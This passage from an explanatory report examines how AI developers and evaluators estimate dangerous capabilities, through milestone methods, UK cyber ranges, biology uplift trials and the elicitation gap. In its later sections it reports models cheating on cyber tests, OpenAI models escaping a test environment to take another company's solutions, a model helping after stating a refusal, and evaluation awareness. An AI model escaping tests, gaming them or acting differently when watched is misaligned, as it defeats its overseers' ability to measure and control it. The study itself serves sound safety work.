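If a model made no progress on a milestone, Phuong and colleagues used the "expert best-of-N" method to measure how much help it needed. Each time the model had to act, they sampled N continuations and ranked them by the probability the model assigned to each. A human expert then chose the first that seemed likely to make progress. The further down the list the expert had to look, the more help the model received.

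They measured the help in bits, a unit of information. Choosing the continuation in position $i$ counts as $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits of help: 1 bit for the first, about 2.6 for the second and about 6.8 for the tenth. They converted this into a probability of success by giving each choice a probability of $1/(i(i+1))$ and multiplying these probabilities together.

This formula lowers the estimate at every step, including the easy ones. If the expert accepts the model's first suggestion ten times in a row, the model has needed almost no help, but its estimated chance of success is $1/2^{10}$, or less than one in a thousand. Højmark's team point out that an evaluator could keep adding trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to an easy task until it required as many bits as a hard one. The model would still complete the easy task far more often, so no formula can reliably convert bits into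 success rates.

As a last resort, Phuong and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would produce the human-written solution. The estimate covers only one of a vast number of possible solutions, so it may be many orders of magnitude too low.

### How the estimates compared with real success rates

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone and expert methods on ten harmless tasks, using two OpenAI models that are now old, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They chose tasks in which each part depended on the one before, which should have suited the milestone method. They ran each whole task 100 times and each milestone 100 times.

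The milestone estimates were good when a run counted as a success only if the model submitted every intermediate result in the right order. Nine of the ten true success rates fell inside the 97.5% confidence intervals. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten fell outside, and the estimates were generally too low. For example, the milestone estimate for a task that involved searching through folders of puzzles was 39%, but the model got the final answer right 79% of the time.

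Models often reached the right answer without following the listed steps. Some guessed an intermediate result or did not submit it. In one problem, Højmark's team expected the model to work in kilometres per hour, but it used marathons per hour. An attacker wouldn't care how the model reached the answer, so the final answer is the better standard for judging danger.

The starting position also affected the results. On the hardest task, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor. When attempts at the second milestone started from these solutions, the estimated success rate for the whole task was 0.1%. Starting from a human-written solution raised the estimate to 4.3%. The true rate was about 1%, counting only runs that followed the listed steps. A prepared start can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

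The expert method did much worse. Its estimates bore little relation to the true success rates and were too low on every task. On the simplest task, repeatedly doubling a number, the model succeeded 96% of the time but the estimate was 0.4%. Højmark's team proposed having the expert count how many suggestions would make progress, instead of recording the position of the first good one. This was more accurate on most tasks, but the estimate was only 24% for a calculation about freon gas that the model got right 91% of the time.

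In safety decisions, an estimate that is too low is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look further from a capability than it is. Højmark's team concluded that developers shouldn't use any of these methods for critical decisions except running the whole task repeatedly. But they thought milestones could work well for a few tasks whose steps have only one plausible order, such as installing Bitcoin software, creating a wallet and then generating an address.

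Milestones can also make a task too easy, because telling the model which intermediate results to submit may reveal the plan. Højmark et al. note that choosing the right experiment might be much harder than carrying it out, and a test with fixed submission points would not measure that difficulty.

### Ten failures at every milestone

Researchers are still working out what failed milestone tests can establish. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten unaided runs at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of success in a single full trial. But someone misusing a model can keep trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) used the same results to calculate how many attempts someone could make while the chance of any attempt succeeding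 stayed at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence.

The number of attempts the record covers depends on whether the model keeps its progress after a failure. If an attempt is one try at one milestone, the record covers at least 169 attempts when each failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only ten when the model keeps its progress. For $B$ attempts at $k$ milestones, each with a small probability $p$ of success, the chance of finishing is roughly $Bp^k$ in the first case and $(Bp)^k/k!$ in the second. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the chance of finishing if failures erase everything, but multiplies it by about 16 if progress is kept. People working on a real project can often save their work, so the figure of ten may be more relevant.

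Both figures depend on assumptions that the milestone tests don't check. They assume that the model can't skip a milestone or take another route, and that it never does better in use than it did from the prepared starting positions. The second assumption rules out a common cause that would make the model succeed at several milestones together.

### The UK's simulated networks

Cybersecurity evaluators now need these estimators less, because models finish whole exercises often enough that evaluators can count the successes. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs simulated computer networks called cyber ranges, in which a model must carry out a long attack without human help. In its earlier ranges, experts arranged the attack as a chain of steps that began after the attacker gained initial access to the network. These ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

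*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper from the institute, covers two such exercises. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. The institute compared models released between August 2024 and February 2026, mostly by the average number of steps they completed. It gave them fixed budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

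The Decoder reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a later version did better and also finished Cooling Tower.

The institute then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which gives the latest results, from 1 December, reports that both models found unintended attack paths there.

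| Exercise | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps) | GPT-4o | 1.7 steps on average, with 10 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.8 steps on average, with 10 million tokens; 16 in the April comparison |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 steps on average; finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
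| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower (7 steps) | Most recent models as of February 2026 | 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Finished no attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Finished all 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Finished all 12 runs |

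GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Its median time was 15.4 hours, down from 42.6, and its median cost was $168, down from $429 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. A real company's defenders might have noticed and stopped the attack.

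### Whether steps remaining measure distance

Counting completed steps can overstate how close a model is to finishing a task, because the remaining steps may take longer. In the best single run in the institute's paper, the model completed 22 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, or more than two-thirds. Those steps accounted for only about 6 of the 14 hours that the institute estimated a human expert would need, so the run was less than halfway through in expert time. The completed steps would have taken the expert about 16 minutes each on average, and the remaining ten about 48 minutes each.

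Expert time is probably the better unit, but it is also uncertain. By April, the AI Security Institute estimated around 20 hours for The Last Ones. The institute also notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, while they easily complete others that people find hard. An hour of expert work may therefore be a large obstacle for a model or hardly any.

Averages can also mislead. The April version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, six more than Claude Opus 4.6, but three of its ten attempts completed all 32. If the average covers the same ten attempts, the other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6, so most of the improvement came from the three complete runs.

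The number of steps remaining also didn't predict how soon a model would finish. Cooling Tower looked much further out of reach than The Last Ones, since the best models as of February completed no more than a fifth of its steps on average. By May, an updated version of Mythos Preview had finished both.

One hard step can hide whether a model could do the steps after it. A model that gets stuck on the ninth step of a 32-step task receives the same score whether it could do all of the remaining 23 steps or none of them. Starting the model from prepared positions further along, as Phuong and colleagues did, would help to tell these cases apart, even if multiplying the results gives a poor estimate for the whole task. Fixed computing budgets can also distort the results because they cut off the longest tasks first, as the AI Security Institute found.

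Counting steps still has an advantage over recording only success or failure. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and that result alone gave no warning that GPT-6 Astra would then succeed in every completed run. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Measuring partial progress might have given some warning, although it is harder to define in an exercise with no planted route.

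### Passing the parts but failing the whole

The main objection to testing parts is that a model may pass all of them and still fail at the whole task. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes a model that failed at the whole task but had not passed every part. GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In challenges that test individual skills, it scored 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting software flaws, but only 52% on evading detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. It may have failed against the hardened targets because of a skill it hadn't mastered, which is what testing parts is meant to reveal.

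Biology has a similar gap. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multistage procedure. Writing a protocol doesn't test manual skill, so again nobody had passed every part.

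This objection only slightly weakens the case for testing parts to rule out a capability. If a model passes every part and then fails a fuller test, the developer has spent money on testing and may have added unnecessary safeguards.

The problem is worse if a model can skip the listed steps, because it may then fail a supposedly necessary step and still complete the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models broke the rules or used shortcuts in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on cyber tests. In the ExploitGym incident, OpenAI's models left the test environment and took the solutions from another company's systems. A list of the benchmark's intended steps would not have included this route.

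Evaluators can reduce this problem by choosing steps that every route requires. Physical steps are the best candidates, because a model can't avoid the need for fissile material or a living culture. Software tasks have fewer such steps, so evaluators can instead grade the outcome regardless of the route, as Højmark and colleagues did when they counted only final answers.

Zero Energy takes this approach further by having no intended route for a model to depart from. But it simulates nearly a whole attack, so it loses much of the ease and safety of testing parts. It took five months to design, build and secure, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time the institute tested them.

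## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

The UK's cyber ranges test what a model can do by itself. Most biological thresholds concern what a person could do with a model's help, so developers and outside researchers also run uplift trials. They randomly assign people to use either a model or only ordinary resources such as internet search, and compare how well the two groups do on harmless tasks that resemble part of a threat.

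These trials match the wording of the thresholds more closely than a benchmark can. A benchmark measures how well a model answers questions written by specialists, but a novice has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and act on the model's advice. The thresholds are also mostly about the help a model adds, and a benchmark score doesn't show how far the novice would have got with a search engine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, treats benchmarks and uplift studies as distinct methods.

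Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a third condition, in which the model does the tasks alone. They then calculate two ratios:

$$U = \frac{C}{H}, \qquad S = \frac{C}{\max(H, A)}$$

Here $H$ is the score of people without AI, $A$ is the score of the AI alone, and $C$ is the score of people and AI combined. $U$ measures uplift. If $S$ is below 1, people and AI together scored lower than the better of the two did alone.

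The uplift ratio is easy to compare across studies, but it doesn't show the success rate without the model. A value of 5 could mean a rise from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, $U$ is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a sign that the model lets people do something they couldn't do before, although in a small trial it could also come from one lucky participant.

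### Novices answering biology questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biological weapons. Ten novices, with backgrounds such as English or philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program in Python, and most did a single coding task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

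In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models had an accuracy of over 17%, compared with about 5% for those without, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper reports that they were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

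Models helped novices on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices' average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts without AI. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. This comparison probably overstates how well the novices did relative to the experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

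The exception was a long virology design task, on which people scored 58% without models and 53% with them. Everyone doing this task received the published paper the task was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the advantage of having a model, since nobody had to find the right source. If so, part of the uplift on other tasks may have come from finding sources faster. The result is also less reliable than the others because the team accidentally left a section out of the participants' instructions.

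Models working alone often score higher than the people using them. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench the scores were about 61% and 42%, and on a test about human pathogens both scored 41%. Novices with models scored clearly higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with 28% against 21% for the best model. But a few participants had found that test's questions online, and the team stopped collecting data on it early, so this result is weak evidence that the people added anything.

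Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some of the lost accuracy probably came from people overruling correct answers. A user could recover much of that accuracy by learning when to copy the model. A developer that looks only at novices' results may therefore underestimate how much the model would help a slightly more skilled user, and one that looks only at the model's own score will overestimate how much it currently helps most novices.

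### Novices in a laboratory

The research nonprofit Active Site ran the 153-participant laboratory trial mentioned in the previous section. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks from June to August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use both the internet and models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models were current in mid-2025, included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and ran without safety filters.

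Participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team used a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The team gave participants objectives but no instructions, and they had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The team's preregistered main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task.

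| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people completed the core tasks with the internet alone and four with models. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. No single task showed a statistically significant difference across all participants. Cell growing came closest, and the difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% succeeded with models, 62.5% without). The group with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

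Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also looked at how far everyone got. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a group that gets ahead early in a task will tend to stay ahead. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that models raise success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore that models help modestly, but the trial was too small to confirm it.

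### From right answers to working experiments

The two studies used models of the same generation, which raised novices' accuracy on the computer three-and-a-half-fold but had no clear effect on whether novices could complete the laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written, computer-based and laboratory studies, and these two differ in their tasks, participants and measures. Still, they are good evidence that a large gain in answering questions does not bring an equally large gain in the laboratory, because even the top of the laboratory trial's interval is below the gain in accuracy.

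One explanation is that text is a poor way to teach manual skill. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, people with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

But some participants went wrong before they began the lab work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. The DNA task begins with choosing the right pieces from a list, which takes no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 model users who ordered materials as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered several pieces that happened to include the right ones. According to the notebooks, only 29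 went on to use the right pieces and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, whereas the original count of 56 implied a success rate of 21% for the practical part.

The 41% may overstate how easy the practical work is, since the people who chose correctly may have been more able in general. But the reanalysis shows that wrong advice accounts for part of the gap, and that part should shrink as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded prompts better.

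Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that basic laboratory skill was never much of a barrier. They think a novice can learn routine techniques within weeks, and that only expert judgement, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar failure, takes years. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the novices with only the internet learned to grow cells. But fewer than a fifth assembled the DNA or produced the virus, so eight weeks was not enough for most of them to learn everything they needed.

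### What the laboratory trial could have missed

The trial did not find an effect, but it does not rule one out. With the internet group's success rate of 6.6% as the baseline, the trial's interval is compatible with models having cut success to below 2% or raised it to about 17%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them.

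Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming a model is safe test whether its effect is smaller than a limit chosen in advance. They give a fivefold improvement as an example of an effect worth worrying about. Active Site's result is well below that, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. Whether a doubling would be tolerable depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how much harm each successful attack would do, and the trial can't measure either.

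Some features of the trial probably made the models look less useful than they could be. Participants had four hours of training in how to use them, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. The rules also forbade study outside the sessions, whereas a determined attacker could practise for months. But participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so heavier use without better technique might not have changed the results much.

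The tasks were also easier than the real work, partly for safety and partly to fit the time available. The virus was simpler to build than influenza, and the team had simplified the DNA assembly. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or join the steps into one project. This could bias the result in either direction, because a model might add little to the parts the team left out or simplified, or novices might need its help most there.

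Both studies also tested only novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that states and similarly equipped groups may gain relatively less because they are already capable, but that even a modest improvement in their abilities could matter more. One of the laboratory trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define in novel research than in an established procedure.

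### Results that arrive after newer models

Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. Participants received GPT-5 partway through and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end, too late for either to affect much of their work. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and the reanalysis of the transcripts followed in November. By then Anthropic said its Fable 5 model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The only large laboratory trial of novices therefore tested models that are now more than a year old.

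The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but it took four people more than a year of focused work. More money would not necessarily make such trials faster. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers run on each new model. This would work only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, so it doesn't help with models whose weights are already public.

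Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using older trials to predict the uplift from a new model. Their formula is

$$U \approx \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \cdots + \beta_n B_n$$

where each $B$ is the model's score on a benchmark and each $\beta$ is a weight estimated from past trials. A developer would run a new trial when the predicted uplift crossed a limit. Estimating the weights would take more comparable trials than there are benchmarks in the formula, and the field has very few. Saturated benchmarks would also be of little use in it. According to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026), Stephen Turner and colleagues now have funding to study how well benchmark scores track real laboratory ability.

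### How developers have used trials

Developers usually can't wait for a laboratory trial, so they have people write plans or protocols and ask experts to grade them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

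Zhang and colleagues call the uplift in these trials notable and cite it as one factor in Anthropic's decision to give Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Trials with groups this small could hardly have ruled that out unless the model had been almost useless, but their results could still inform a precautionary decision. McCaslin and colleagues caution that the trial's value may be limited if outsiders can't examine how the company ran it.

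Anthropic ran two more biology trials for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the results, people who used the model to write a virology protocol averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be less useful than its predecessor, so a difference of one failure may be noise. The improvement with Mythos Preview is larger, but participants were still well short of a working protocol.

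*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon trial in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some used only internet search, and some began with search and then revised their plans with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Amazon decided in advance that an improvement would count as material uplift only if it was at least a tenth of the grading scale, was statistically significant after a strict correction for testing many measures, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones.

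Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon trained the model further and updated its content filters before releasing it more widely, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the limits. The repeat test included these new safeguards, so it doesn't show that the model lost the underlying ability.

Amazon's strict standard makes false alarms rare but missed dangers more likely. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend accepting more false alarms to miss fewer dangers. Each group had 35 to 49 people, so the lack of confirmed biological uplift is fairly weak evidence that the model gave no help. Graders rated some of the model's instructions as expert-level in every domain, from 19% of the sample in biology to 69% in chemistry. But as in the laboratory trial, good instructions did not reliably lead to better results.

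The outcome of a trial also depends on what the control group uses. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either Reflection's new model, Beam, or a competitor's model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial involved no laboratory work, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Reflection wanted to know how much risk Beam's release would add to what was already available, so comparing it with a rival model made sense. But that comparison is a poor way to judge how near Beam is to thresholds like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, which refer to the tools available in 2023 and 2021 respectively. If every developer compared its new model only with the latest rival, each might find little difference while the total help available to a novice kept growing.

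## How far a test falls short of what a model can do

An uplift trial can understate how much a model helps if participants use it poorly, as some may have done in Active Site's laboratory trial. Tests without human participants can also understate what a model can do if evaluators fail to elicit its best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test elicited and what a more determined effort would elicit.

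The gap between a model's test score and what it can do nearly always makes the model look safer than it is. Repeating a test reduces random error, which can push a score up or down. But weak elicitation lowers the score every time, so repeating the same weak test only makes evaluators more confident in a number that is too low.

If a model completes a dangerous task, the developer knows the model has the capability, even if the prompts were poor. The main drawback of stopping short of a full demonstration is that the developer has only a partial result, and must work out how much of the shortfall is due to the model and how much to the test.

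Nobody knows the most a model can do, so the Frontier Model Forum advises comparing a test result with what the relevant adversaries could achieve with the model. The same result can therefore fall slightly short of what a lone novice could achieve and far short of what a state with its own AI engineers could.

### Where the gap comes from

Refusals are the easiest cause of a shortfall to see. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it found that two other models had scored higher on its human pathogens test, but only counting the questions they answered. Claude Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 had refused 35%.

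Evaluators can count refusals as wrong answers or leave them out, and neither method is fully satisfactory. Suppose a model refuses 35% of the questions and gets 65% of the rest right. It scores 42% if refusals count as wrong and 65% if they are left out. Its real ability could be anywhere from 42% to 77%, depending on how it would have done on the questions it refused. If a model refuses 90% of the questions, the range is 90 percentage points wide, which makes it almost useless.

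A model can refuse a task and still help with it. On one task involving biological AI tools, the GPT-5.5 version stated a refusal in every run but often went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the original task's requirements. SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions from the few runs without refusals.

Poor tools and instructions also lower scores. The same version of GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes lost marks for simple errors, such as wrong indentation in a Python script. The Frontier Model Forum recommends distinguishing between problems that anyone could easily fix, problems that only some adversaries could overcome, and fundamental limits on the model. An indentation error is easy to fix, so it is weak evidence of how far a model is from a dangerous capability.

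A test may also stop a model before it has finished, or use a model that has had no extra training in the relevant skill. A model may recognise that it is being tested ("evaluation awareness") and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. According to Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

### Early estimates in training compute

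Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to put a size on the gap. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as giving it a web browser or having it choose among many candidate answers. The gains came from different benchmarks, so they converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

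$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used to train the model, and $C'$ is the compute it would have taken to reach the improved score by training alone. A value of 5 means the technique raised the score on that benchmark as much as five times the training compute would have.

One of Davidson and colleagues' examples is Toolformer, a small model trained further to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. They therefore estimate that the further training helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. It cost about 0.1% as much as the original training.

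Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Any further training typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The paper estimates that GPT-4 took about $50 million of computing to train, so those limits would be $500,000 and $5,000. Far more people could afford that than could afford to train a frontier model. Some techniques, however, made a model about 100 times as expensive to run.

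Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in the individual estimates. They also could not tell how much several techniques would improve a model when combined. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have built many of these techniques into their products. For example, OpenAI trains its current reasoning models to think before answering, whereas in 2023 users had to ask for step-by-step reasoning. Test results for such a model already include part of the gain, so multiplying its training compute by 5 or 20 would count that part twice.

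### Scores at larger computing budgets

More recent measurements concern how many tokens a model may use during a test. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity.

In the AI Security Institute's tests, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a limit of 10 million would have recorded no completions, even for models that could finish with 30 million.

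The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. On software engineering tasks, success rates rose by about 25% when the budget went from one million to ten million tokens. The gain on mathematics and academic questions was around 22%.

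On The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, scores rose "log-linearly" with the budget. In other words, each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same amount:

$$\text{score} \approx a + b \log_{10}(\text{tokens})$$

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports this pattern for seven models, with no plateau. An evaluator therefore can't measure the gap by subtracting the test result from a maximum score. The estimated gap depends on how large a budget the evaluator thinks an attacker would have, and each further gain of the same size requires ten times the budget.

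On other tasks, the gains may shrink as the budget grows. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four AI agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents kept improving over the whole range, but after a certain point each tenfold increase added less than the one before.

The paper compares a single long run with many independent runs using Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Independent runs gain exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, and on the standard Elo scale a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning. This makes sense if only the best result from each set of runs counts, since a set with ten times as many runs is ten times as likely to contain the best one overall. At first, a long run gained more than this from extra tokens. It eventually gained less, and from then on starting new runs was more efficient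 than extending the old one.

An evaluator who only extends single runs may therefore underestimate an attacker who starts many runs. But the attacker benefits from more runs only if they can recognise the best result. This is often easy in a cyberattack, where a successful exploit gives access to a system, and harder in biology, where checking a design may require a laboratory experiment.

A larger budget does not always help. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) calculated how completed runs would have scored if they had stopped at lower budgets, which avoids confusing the effect of the budget with random differences between runs. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, success rose with spending because agents could explore for longer and had more chances to recover from mistakes. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work, more expensive runs didn't necessarily do better. Agents often spent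 the extra money on more searches after missing the crucial piece of information.

Some tests are also too easy to show the effect of a larger token budget. The AI Security Institute allows only 2.5 million tokens on its suite of narrower cyber tasks, yet Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest ones, which would take a person up to 12 hours. A larger budget could hardly have raised those scores, but it might have made a big difference on a harder task.

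### How evaluators narrow the gap

Developers can remove much of the error that refusals cause by giving evaluators a version of the model without safeguards. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio received several versions built on the same underlying model. Some had the full safeguards of the public product. Others lacked the separate classifiers that block biological requests, but the model itself could still refuse them. A "railfree" version, which OpenAI has not released, had neither kind of biological safeguard.

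Switching off the classifiers had not been enough to show what earlier models could do. With its classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra refused every request in SecureBio's test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, while the railfree version scored 72.8%. Without the railfree version, SecureBio could have said almost nothing about the model's ability on this task.

The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers refused only 2.1% of the same requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. In some answers, the first version replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and then helped with the evasion, which SecureBio thought could still help someone with a dangerous sequence. Measuring the model's ability and checking its safeguards required different versions, and a result from one would have been misleading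 about the other.

Outside testers may try approaches that the developer's staff overlooked. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of GPT-6.2 Astra, but SecureBio chose its own methods. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. For GPT-5.5 it had eight days, in which three of its experts spent about 22 hours talking to the model. Some people who use a model after its release will have months to find better prompts and tools, so even a good outside test still falls somewhat short of what the model can do.

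Government testers can get similar access. The Zero Energy results in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also come from versions of the models without cyber safeguards.

OpenAI has also changed how it sets and reports budgets. In *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company writes that it measures capabilities at a model's maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". This is an upper bound only among the settings OpenAI offers. An attacker could exceed it with better tools or more attempts.

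The GPT-5.6 system card shows how scores change with reasoning effort, which is more useful than a single score for judging how far a test falls short of what the model can do. If the curve is still rising at the highest setting, the test has probably not reached the model's best. But a flat curve may only mean that extra reasoning doesn't make up for a missing tool.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

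In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to get close to the maximum dangerous capability of OpenAI's gpt-oss before its release. Publishing the model's weights would let attackers retrain it, so the researchers trained versions inside OpenAI to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a technically skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

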